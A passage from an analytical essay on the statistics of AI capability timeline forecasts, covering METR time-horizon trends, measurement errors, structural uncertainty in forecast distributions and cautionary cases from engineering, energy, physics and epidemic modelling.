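
Moss refitted all four shapes to the full data. The largest difference between their scores fell to about 3 points, so the early years did not help distinguish the shapes, although METR had expected them to. But the refit doesn't fully answer the objection, because with the early models included, the trend has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that any single smooth curve fits poorly. The shapes may have similar scores partly because they all miss the kink. Two straight lines joined at that point would be an obvious alternative, but Moss did not fit them because his models take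 so long to run. He also argued that data from before the kink are of little use for forecasting, which again makes the choice of data window a matter of judgement.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, as Moss warned. His model treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly, although METR usually had only a few successful attempts to estimate it from, and for some tasks none.

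### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau has as much support as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped logistic curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, then slows. They dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

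That comparison favours the sigmoid because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the horizon itself. If the horizons are in minutes, an error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes, which is negligible for the newest models but 150 times GPT-2's horizon. The earliest models therefore barely affect the fit, which mainly reflects the last year or so of data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, since each curve minimises a different quantity.

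The sigmoid also implies a doubling time that can be checked. On a sigmoid, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the share of the ceiling that remains:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − *H*/ceiling)

At the inflection point, the horizon *H* is half the ceiling, so the growth rate is half its initial value and the doubling time is twice as long. In METR's data, the horizon has instead doubled faster since 2024 than before.

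New measurements soon exceeded the curve. o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had one of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The sigmoid reached its halfway point between those releases, so its ceiling must be roughly four hours. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and its corrected figure for that model is 12 hours.

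This rules out one sigmoid, but a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would still fit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page for new measurements, METR objects more generally that before growth slows, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. That is a reason to ignore any particular ceiling, including one far above current measurements, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

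Ge and colleagues use their second model to explain how a plateau could follow a long exponential. They treat ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1, and give each its own sigmoid. They prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last. In their fit, the inflection point was in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. If they are right, extending METR's straight line amounts to forecasting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. No one could confirm or refute that in advance from the horizon data. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

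### Constant errors hardly matter

The comparisons so far take the horizons themselves as correct. If each one is instead *k* times too high, the date moves by a fixed amount, as it did for errors in Cotra's compute requirement. With a doubling time of *T*, the delay is

*T* × log₂(*k*)

however far away the milestone is. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at a doubling time of 4 months.

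| Horizons too high by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 89 days | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 12 months | 17 months | 28 months |

The last row is a realistic case. Kwa and colleagues gave a few repairs to METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR bases its horizons on people with little knowledge of the project, so a horizon measured against experienced staff could be much shorter. But if the ratio stays constant, correcting for it delays the forecast by little more than two years, even at the slowest doubling time.

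As with the growth rate of compute, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon is half as long, the wait grows by 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time is twice as long, it grows by 4.8 years.

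Moss's results can be used to test the log₂(*k*) rule. He distinguishes two 80% time horizons. The first is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, and the second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. The second horizon is much shorter, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. The ratio is 26, or 4.7 doublings, so at his doubling time of 4.3 months, switching to the second definition should delay the forecast by 20 months. His straight-line model gives the same delay, from December 2032 to August 2034 for the 125-year horizon. The quadratic gives only 10 months, because later doublings on that curve take less time. Moss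 summarised the effect as no more than about a year, which is roughly right for the accelerating shapes but too low for exponential growth.

The size of the ratio is in dispute. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent systems were twice as high as METR's, whereas Moss's were much lower. The statistician suspected that Moss had mixed tasks that people had been timed on with tasks whose length had only been estimated, which makes difficulty look less predictable. This is a large disagreement about what AI can reliably do today, but a constant ratio of this kind has only a modest effect on the forecast dates.

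### Errors that change the slope

The log₂(*k*) rule fails when *k* differs between old and new systems. Suppose that two years of data show six doublings, one every 4 months, and that a milestone is ten doublings away. If every measured horizon is twice too high, the milestone is eleven doublings away and arrives 4 months later than forecast. If instead the first horizon is correct and the error grows steadily to a factor of two by the last, the two years contained only five doublings of 4.8 months each. The remaining eleven then take 53 months instead of 40, a delay of 13 months, which is about the same as a constant tenfold error would cause.

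Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs for which annotators had estimated how long a person would need. The annotators underestimated the time for easy repairs. Four repairs that they expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average. Because weaker models succeed mainly on easy tasks, their horizons came out too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on this benchmark and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a slightly longer horizon on this benchmark than on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models.

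In METR's main series, by contrast, the newest horizons are the least certain. No task is longer than 30 hours and few are close to that, so the success curve fitted to a strong system depends heavily on its results on shorter tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
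| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, giving the system a better record shortens its horizon because METR's curve assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain. When a system fails a few of them anyway, the best fit becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction for noise is based on METR's estimate that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and on the fact that the longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates.

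All these figures are within METR's confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. But most of the changes lower the newest horizons and have little effect on older ones. Noise in the task lengths, for example, made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. METR had already corrected a statistical mistake that inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, lowering some by up to 20%. If the remaining errors also inflate recent horizons more, growth since 2024 has been slower than the 89-day doubling time suggests. METR is still very unsure of the noise correction and could not rule out that it should be zero.

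The problem has grown since then. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. A modeller estimating the latest doubling time must therefore either leave out the newest systems or rely on the least certain part of the series.

### What a longer horizon measures

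Doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, and found it close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So an AI system that can do 3-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

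Their version predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. It mainly changes the horizons of systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and a few of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The correction therefore addresses another error that varies along the series, and it affects doubling times for windows that start in the GPT-4 era.

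Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. They plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's series. Ability on METR's tasks has therefore risen fairly steadily, regardless of how horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are interpreted.

The conversion matters more for forecasts, because nobody has measured it beyond 30 hours. Even if ability keeps rising at the same pace, the horizon grows superexponentially when each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last, and its growth slows when each doubling adds more. Lifland's argument that very long tasks all depend on the same few skills amounts to a claim that each doubling adds less difficulty at long task lengths.

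METR's tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings, and going from 30 hours to 125 years takes another 13. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is about four doublings long. At a doubling time of 4 months, a similar stretch somewhere in the unmeasured range would bring the 125-year date forward by up to 16 months, and a steep stretch would delay it. Fitting METR's existing data more closely can't show which to expect, because that would require tasks that take people weeks or years.

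## Does leaving out structural uncertainty always make a distribution too narrow?

Critics of timeline models infer from disagreements like these that the published distributions are too narrow. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A published distribution is conditional, because it assumes that one set of equations is correct.
2. Other sets of equations are also credible.
3. Those equations give different dates.
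4. So a distribution that allowed for all of them would be wider than the published one.

Leaving out structural uncertainty often makes a distribution too narrow, but not always. Adding a rival model can widen the distribution, narrow it, or leave its width unchanged, depending on how widely each model's dates are spread and how the forecasters have already adjusted their inputs.

The premises also need some qualification. AI 2027 gave weights to three growth curves, so its distribution did not assume a single one. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each forecaster gives weights to three ways of estimating when the automated coder arrives, and the model pools the results. But even these forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The third premise fails for some structural choices. In Kwa's model, for example, how labour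 and compute combine makes little difference to the dates.

### The chance that the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined a similar problem in calculations of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of an event *X* on the assumption that the argument behind it, *A*, is sound. The overall probability is

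P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

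For a timeline model, *X* could be "the milestone has not arrived by 2040". Suppose the model gives this a probability of 5%, but there is a 20% chance that its equations are wrong, in which case the probability is 50%. The overall probability is then 14%.

We can bound the correction without knowing P(*X* | not *A*), because that probability must lie between 0 and 1. The table assumes a 20% chance that the model is wrong.

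| Probability from the model | Lowest possible overall | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 4% | 24% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 20.8% |

If a model has a 20% chance of being wrong, allowing for that can lower a 1% probability only to 0.8%, but can raise it to about 21%. Structural doubt can therefore change the tails of a distribution proportionally much more than its middle. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra doubt could just as well lower a probability as raise it, but they were concerned with tiny probabilities, where almost any alternative estimate is higher.

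They also thought that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That depends on flaws being rare. Their example assumed a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, which they thought was itself rather optimistic. In one statistical model, 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model within nine months, so a flaw probability of tens of per cent seems more realistic for timeline models. Even a stated 10% could then be far too low, as the table shows.

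An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of each separately. In AI 2027, the theory includes the idea that time horizon measures progress towards a superhuman coder, the model includes the 10% cut in each doubling time, and the speed-up bug was a calculation error. Structural uncertainty covers theory and model, but a bug is neither structural nor parameter uncertainty. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess, based on how often hospitals get drug doses wrong. titotal says the AI 2027 code is about 300 lines long. If each line counts as one calculation, the chance of at least one mistake is about 26%, not including the chance that the theory or the model is wrong.

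A second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent. If each argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 4%. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model share too many equations to be fully independent, so using both reduces the doubt by less.

### Variance within and between models

The law of total variance gives the effect on the overall spread. If *D* is the date and *M* is the model,

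Var(*D*) = E[Var(*D* | *M*)] + Var(E[*D* | *M*])

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their mean dates. Sampling the inputs of a single model estimates only that model's contribution to the first term, however many samples the modeller takes.

Moss's forecasts in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* show how large the second term, the variance between models, can be. For the 125-year horizon, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. If both distributions are roughly normal, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are 0.60 and 0.94 years and the variances are 0.35 and 0.87 years squared. The means are then about 2.25 years apart, the distance between the midpoints of the intervals. If the models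 have weights *w* and 1 − *w* and their means are Δ years apart, the variance between them is *w*(1 − *w*)Δ².

| Weight on the quadratic | Variance within models | Variance between models | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 years |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.93 years |
| 50% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 1.37 years |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.13 years |
| 100% | 0.87 | 0 | 0.94 years |

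In this example, the critics are right that leaving out structural uncertainty makes the distribution too narrow. With equal weights, two thirds of the variance lies between the models. The mixture's 95% interval runs from about October 2028 to July 2033, a span of 57 months, which is twice as wide as the straight line's interval. Even a forecaster who is 90% sure of the straight line would need a standard deviation more than 50% larger than that model's.

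The exact share of the variance that lies between the models is uncertain. Using Moss's means instead of the midpoints raises it from 67% to 73%, because the means are slightly further apart. But the intervals are probably too narrow, as Moss warned. If the true intervals were twice as wide, the variance within the models would be four times as large, and only about a third of the total would lie between them.

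The calculation also counts only differences between the chosen models. As titotal points out, most of the six curves in the AI 2027 critique assume that current trends continue, that superhuman coding is possible in the near future, and that time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. An error in one of these shared assumptions would affect all the curves that rely on it, so it adds nothing to the variance between them.

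### When another model narrows the range

If two models have the same mean date but standard deviations of 3 years and 0.5 years, an equally weighted mixture of them has a standard deviation of about 2.2 years. A forecaster who had published only the wider model would therefore get a narrower distribution by including the other one.

More generally, suppose the published model has a standard deviation of *s*₁ and the rival has a standard deviation of *s*₂, a weight of *w* and a mean Δ years away. The mixture has a larger variance than the published model only if

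*s*₂² + (1 − *w*)Δ² > *s*₁²

With the numbers above, the two means would have to be more than 4.2 years apart. If the two models are equally wide, any difference between their means widens the distribution.

Adding Moss's third rising curve, the power law, shows the narrowing effect in real forecasts. The power law's interval for the 125-year horizon has a midpoint between those of the straight line and the quadratic. Although this interval is the widest of the three, giving all three curves equal weight lowers the total variance from 1.88 to 1.67 and leaves less of the mixture's probability at the extremes.

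The same could happen with Lifland's late tail. His inputs gave the AI Futures Model a 90th percentile of 2062, before his adjustments, whereas most runs of Kwa's model finish by the mid-2030s. If nearly all of Kwa's runs finished well before 2062, an equal mixture would have a 90th percentile near the 80th percentile of Lifland's distribution, which is earlier than 2062. (The two models forecast different milestones, so this is only a rough comparison.)

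Jurkovic's forecasts for AI 2027 show that allowing for outside factors need not widen a forecast either. His two methods gave 80% intervals of 2025 to 2033 and 2025 to 2044. His final interval, which accounted for both methods and for factors outside them, was 2026 to 2040, which is wider than the first but five years narrower than the second.

### Ranges that already include structural doubt

Some forecasters widen a parameter's range because they doubt the model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example when they estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's 80% interval for real work was one week to 12 years, a 600-fold range. When he converted this into a horizon on METR's tasks, it became one month to 1,200 years, a 14,400-fold range. Much of the extra width reflects structural doubt about how well the benchmark represents real work.

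They similarly widened the 80% interval for the doubling time, from 2.5–9 months in March 2025 to 0.5–18 months at the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. They did this partly because the trend might change by then and partly because the starting set of tasks would be different. Pooling their model with a rival that represented the same doubts would count those doubts twice.

Widening a parameter's range is an imperfect substitute for including a rival model, though, because it helps only if the forecast date is sensitive to that parameter. On AI 2027's superexponential curve, even the 14,400-fold range for the required horizon adds little to the spread of dates, and no range for that horizon could represent a plateau.

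### The right width in the wrong place

A wrong structure can also move a distribution without changing its width. Suppose a forecaster's normal distribution has the right standard deviation, but its centre is two standard deviations too early. Its 90% interval will then contain the outcome only 36% of the time. Doubling the width of the interval would restore 90% coverage, but correcting the centre would do so without widening the interval.

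Poor coverage therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster's distribution was too narrow. The distribution could instead be biased in one direction, and the remedy would then be to find the missing mechanism. The AI 2027 speed-up bug was this type of error because it made the dates too early.

Correcting an error can even make the distribution narrower. In AI 2027, for example, the same range of required horizons produces a much wider spread of dates under exponential growth than under superexponential growth. If growth is superexponential, a modeller who assumes exponential growth will publish dates that are too late and too spread out. Cotra's low growth rate for effective compute had a similar effect, because it spread her range of requirements over more years.

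### Dates that never come

Variance isn't useful when a distribution puts some probability on "never". A model that levels off below the milestone has no mean date, so the law of total variance doesn't apply. Quantiles still work because "never" can count as later than every date.

The table adds Moss's saturating curve to the three rising ones, which split the remaining weight equally. It treats the saturating curve as never reaching the 125-year horizon, since almost none of its simulated paths do.

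| Weight on the saturating curve | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | April 2031 | December 2032 |
| 5% | June 2031 | March 2033 |
| 9% | July 2031 | September 2033 |
| 11% | August 2031 | never |
| 25% | January 2032 | never |

The median moves by only nine months between the first row and the last. The 90th percentile moves by nine months as the weight on "never" rises from 0% to 9%, but has no date once that weight passes 10%. Two forecasters with almost identical beliefs, one at 9% and the other at 11%, would therefore publish very different 80% intervals. A forecast that allows for a plateau is easier to interpret if it states the probability of "never" separately from the distribution of dates if the milestone does arrive. Choosing that probability is a separate problem, which also arises when weighting models.

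### Inputs that move together

A modeller also has to decide how the inputs depend on one another, and this choice can change the spread as much as a different growth curve. Suppose a forecast adds up *n* gaps, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit and a correlation of ρ with each of the others. The total has a standard deviation of

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

The total of six independent gaps has a standard deviation of 2.4 units, because long gaps and short ones partly cancel. If the gaps are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 6 units. At a correlation of 0.7, which AI 2027's second method uses, it is 5.2 units.

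Lifland and Jurkovic chose a positive correlation because they thought that if one of the missing abilities was hard for an AI system to acquire, the others probably would be too. AI 2027 therefore avoided the common mistake of treating such errors as independent.

A high correlation between the gaps also raises the chance of an early date, because it makes very short totals more likely. Lifland's medians for the six gaps add up to 24.5 months. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, that would also be the median of the total, and its 80% interval would run from 4.3 to 151 months, the sums of the low and high ends. If the gaps were independent, fewer than one run in twenty would give a total under 4.3 months, since all six gaps would have to be short at once. The median total would also be above 24.5 months. As titotal notes, adding lognormal distributions can give a median larger than the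 sum of their medians, because one very long gap is enough to make the total long.

Ignoring a dependence between inputs can also make the spread too wide. In the AI Futures Model, changing the doubling factor *d* may change the horizon length an automated coder would need. If faster horizon growth usually goes with a longer required horizon, the two effects on the date partly cancel, and drawing the inputs independently exaggerates the spread.

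### An infinite mean from one uncertain number

Parameter uncertainty alone can produce an extremely wide distribution. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this for the date of an intelligence explosion, using a model in which AI does all AI research and each improvement changes the rate of later ones.

The model turns on a ratio *r*, which compares the returns to research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *r* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and capability becomes infinite on a finite date. If *r* is 1 or less, it never does. Without randomness, the wait is

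*t* = 1/(ε × *g*), where ε = β(*r* − 1)

Here *g* is the initial growth rate, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and ε is the growth exponent. Li and colleagues set *g* to match a doubling time of 4.5 months. With *r* at 1.386 and β at 1.01, the wait is about 17 months.

Halving ε doubles the wait, and as ε approaches zero the wait grows without limit. The wait exceeds *t* whenever ε is positive but smaller than 1/(*gt*). If ε could plausibly be anywhere near zero, the probability of a wait longer than *t* is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, so waiting twice as long only halves the chance that the explosion is still to come. The mean wait is then infinite, because waits of 10 to 20 years add about as much to it as waits of 20 to 40 years or 40 to 80, and so does every later doubling. Li and colleagues show that the 1/*t* tail remains when improvements arrive at random times.

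For an illustration, they chose a distribution for *r* with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, taken from an earlier estimate. It gives a 74.3% probability that *r* is above 1. In those cases:

- the median wait is 17.3 months
- 15.0% of waits are longer than five years
- 7.4% are longer than ten years.

Random timing alone has a much smaller effect. If *r* were known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubled capability, 90% of waits would be between about 10 and 32 months. Li and colleagues warn that none of these figures are forecasts of AI development. The figures are a check on the mathematics for one chosen distribution of *r*, and this distribution, or the model itself, may not describe real AI research.

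A single structure can produce a wide distribution. In this example the equations stay the same, yet the mean wait is infinite. But the long tail depends on allowing values of *r* very close to 1. If the modeller had allowed only values above 1.1, no wait in the version without randomness would exceed about five and a half years.

The tail also depends on the milestone. Infinite capability is a mathematical limit, whereas real milestones such as the automated coder require a finite improvement. The same equation without randomness gives the wait for a thousandfold improvement:

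| *r* | Wait for infinite capability | Wait for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.094 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 16 months |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | never | 3.7 years |
| 0.727 | never | 11.2 years |

The waits in the last column are all finite and change smoothly as *r* passes 1. The mean is therefore finite for a finite milestone, although the range of dates is still wide.

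Li and colleagues also changed the structure by adding a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research. With any such delay, capability never becomes infinite, whatever the value of *r*. Growth can still be extremely fast, though: with a three-month delay and *r* at 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A small structural change can thus make a previously certain milestone impossible while only postponing another.

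### The claim that survives

The critics' conclusion needs an extra premise. Leaving out a credible model makes the published distribution too narrow if that model's dates are far enough from the published ones to outweigh any difference in width, and if the forecasters haven't already widened their parameter ranges to compensate. For forecasts with an infinite or undefined mean, the comparison of widths has to use quantiles.

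METR's exponential forecast for a one-month horizon easily meets this condition. Its 80% interval was only about two years wide, and Kwa and colleagues said it left out future changes in the trend. Lifland's distribution for the automated coder has a 90th percentile of 2085, so adding another model could easily shorten its late tail. A credible route to much faster progress would still matter, because he gave dates before mid-2027 only a 10% probability.

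## What happened in other fields when model structure was held fixed?

Nobody can yet check an AI timeline distribution against the date an automated coder arrives, but forecasters in other fields have fixed a model's structure, published a range and later learnt the outcome. Their ranges were often too narrow. Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because authors who want to warn against narrow ranges naturally choose examples that failed. Studies that cover a whole class of measurements or forecasts are more informative, and one of them found that a very simple fixed model can give usable ranges.

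### Models that agree only where there are data

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and engineers worried that the rings might fail in the cold. The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, but no shuttle had launched below 53°F. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, used the data available the night before to estimate the chance that a joint's main O-ring would erode at 31°F.

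Dalal and colleagues had already made this estimate with a single logistic equation and 138 observations (six joints on each of 23 flights). They put the chance at 88% on average, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. Draper added five other equations, gave all six equal weight, then updated the weights based on how well each equation fit the flight data.

| Equation | Weight after updating | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F |
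|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 29% | 90% |
| Probit, a slightly different S-curve | 30% | 85% |
| Complementary log-log, a lopsided S-curve | 28% | 97% |
| Logistic, with the pressure used in leak tests | 6% | 88% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared | 6% | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |

The data nearly eliminated the last equation, but the other five were almost indistinguishable at the temperatures at which shuttles had flown. Pooling all six left the average at 88% and widened the 90% interval to 33–100%. The variance was more than twice that of the logistic equation alone, and about 30% of it came from differences between the equations. Both analyses implied an unacceptable risk, so the case against launching was just as strong with the wider interval.

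Moss's curves for METR's time-horizon data have the same problem, because they fit past results about equally well and diverge later. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with parameters when they varied four uncertain assumptions in a simulation of COVID-19. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, which hospitals could count, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. A model can therefore match all the measured data and still be badly wrong about the quantity of interest. For timeline models, the measured quantity might be benchmark performance and the quantity of interest the ability to do real research.

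Searching for the best-fitting equation adds more error. Draper describes a simulation in which J. L. Adams applied 114 strategies for building a regression model to small data sets of 10 to 70 points. The outcome had no connection to the predictors, so the average p-value should have been 0.5. Every strategy that let the data choose the predictors gave an average below 0.01, which would normally count as strong evidence of a relationship. A forecaster who tries several curves on a dozen AI systems and reports the usual error bars for the best one runs the same risk.

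Allowing for more structures can also reduce uncertainty, as the variance formula in the previous section implies. For example, the statistician Ronald Fisher analysed Darwin's measurements of the heights of self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Box and Tiao later allowed a family of error distributions, and Draper notes that this broader model can leave less uncertainty about the difference in height.

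### Ten models of the oil price

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten leading models under 12 scenarios with different assumptions about factors such as supply, demand and economic growth. Their report focused on a "reference" scenario, which they considered a plausible middle case. In this scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

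Using several models did not prevent this miss. The range of $27 to $51 already covered ten models, all of which shared the assumptions of the reference scenario. Draper therefore added the other 11 scenarios, with a combined weight of 68%, and allowed for error in each forecast, with a standard deviation of 25% of the predicted price.

The median stayed at $39, and the 90% interval became three times as wide, running from $20 to $92. But the actual price was below even the 1st percentile of $14. Draper argues that decision-makers with this distribution would have hedged much more, and that everyone had the necessary information in 1980. He is right about the information, but the interval widened mostly upward, away from the actual price. In two scenarios, the OPEC countries suddenly lost production capacity, and the models' average prices were $82 and $121. These scenarios had a combined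 weight of only 8%, yet Draper's figures imply that they contributed about three quarters of the variance between scenarios and models. The lowest scenario averaged $29, more than twice the actual price.

A buyer worried about expensive oil would have learnt much more from the wider distribution than an investor who would lose money if oil became cheap, because the lower end of the interval fell only from $27 to $20.

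### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light many times, so later, better measurements can test the error bars on earlier ones. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They used a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old value by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and the error bars are right, the index should be about 2%.

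They compared the pattern to the overconfidence psychologists had found when asking people for ranges. In typical experiments, between 20% and 45% of the true values fall outside ranges that should contain 98% of them, and both experts and lay people do badly.

The 2002 reprint of Henrion and Fischhoff's paper gives two examples from physics. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1912 by watching charged oil drops. Fifteen years later, his result was found to be off by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The other example is a parameter in particle physics that describes how far nature departs from a certain symmetry. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found an explanation in the experimental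 procedures.

Millikan's equation was sound, but he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment could not reveal the error, because every calculation used the same value. Suppose a laboratory's readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and its method has a hidden bias that is typically 2 units. Averaging 100 readings cuts the random error to 0.1 units, which the laboratory reports as its error. Averaging does not reduce the bias, so the results of two such laboratories typically differ by 2.8 units, or 28 times the reported error.

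The chemist W. J. Youden reported in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' values for a constant almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. He thought the calculated errors had as little to do with the real ones as the laboratory's tidiness did.

Running a timeline model more times has the same limitation as taking more readings in one laboratory, but physicists can compare laboratories. Draper recommends treating each experiment's result as the sum of the true value, a bias specific to that experiment, and random error. The differences between experiments then show how large the biases usually are, which gives more realistic error bars. After many failures to confirm new findings, particle physicists adopted the cruder safeguard of claiming a discovery only if the result is at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts.

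### One model with many parameters

Results from CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, helped to persuade the British government to suppress the COVID-19 epidemic in March 2020. Computational scientists later tested how much uncertainty in the model's 940 inputs affected its results, while keeping its equations fixed. After exploratory runs and advice from the model's developers, they chose 19 inputs to vary and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

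The original forecast for the stricter scenario was 8,700 deaths in Britain over 800 days. When the 19 inputs varied, the average forecast was almost twice as high, and the upper tail extended to five or six times the original figure. The relative uncertainty in the output was about three times that of the inputs. Even so, the distribution lay clearly below the actual death toll. The other scenario assumed a more infectious virus and allowed more intensive-care cases before restrictions began. It came closer to the recorded deaths but also fitted them poorly.

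This does not prove that CovidSim's equations were wrong. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too late, so the real one had probably begun earlier than the modellers assumed. The test also held the virus's reproduction number fixed within each scenario, along with the rules for starting and ending restrictions. Changing these inputs might have been enough to match the data. The Imperial researchers had also never claimed to predict deaths in the months ahead, since they were comparing policies. The case is therefore better evidence about sampling than about equations. Thousands of runs produced a wide, skewed distribution that still missed the data because a few important choices never varied.

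*Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* used a single epidemic model, so it could not capture uncertainty about structure. It did not sample the parameters either, because the resulting ranges would have looked misleadingly precise. Instead, it compared vaccination strategies across a range of possible epidemics and described the numbers as indicative guides. This is more candid than reporting a narrow interval, but readers get no probabilities and have to judge for themselves which epidemic is most likely.

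Climate scientists explore parameter uncertainty by running one model many times with different parameter values, and structural uncertainty by comparing models built by different research institutes. Runs of one model can only produce behaviour that its equations allow, whereas different models can, for example, represent clouds in different ways. But the institutes share data, theory and sometimes computer code, so their models can contain the same mistakes.

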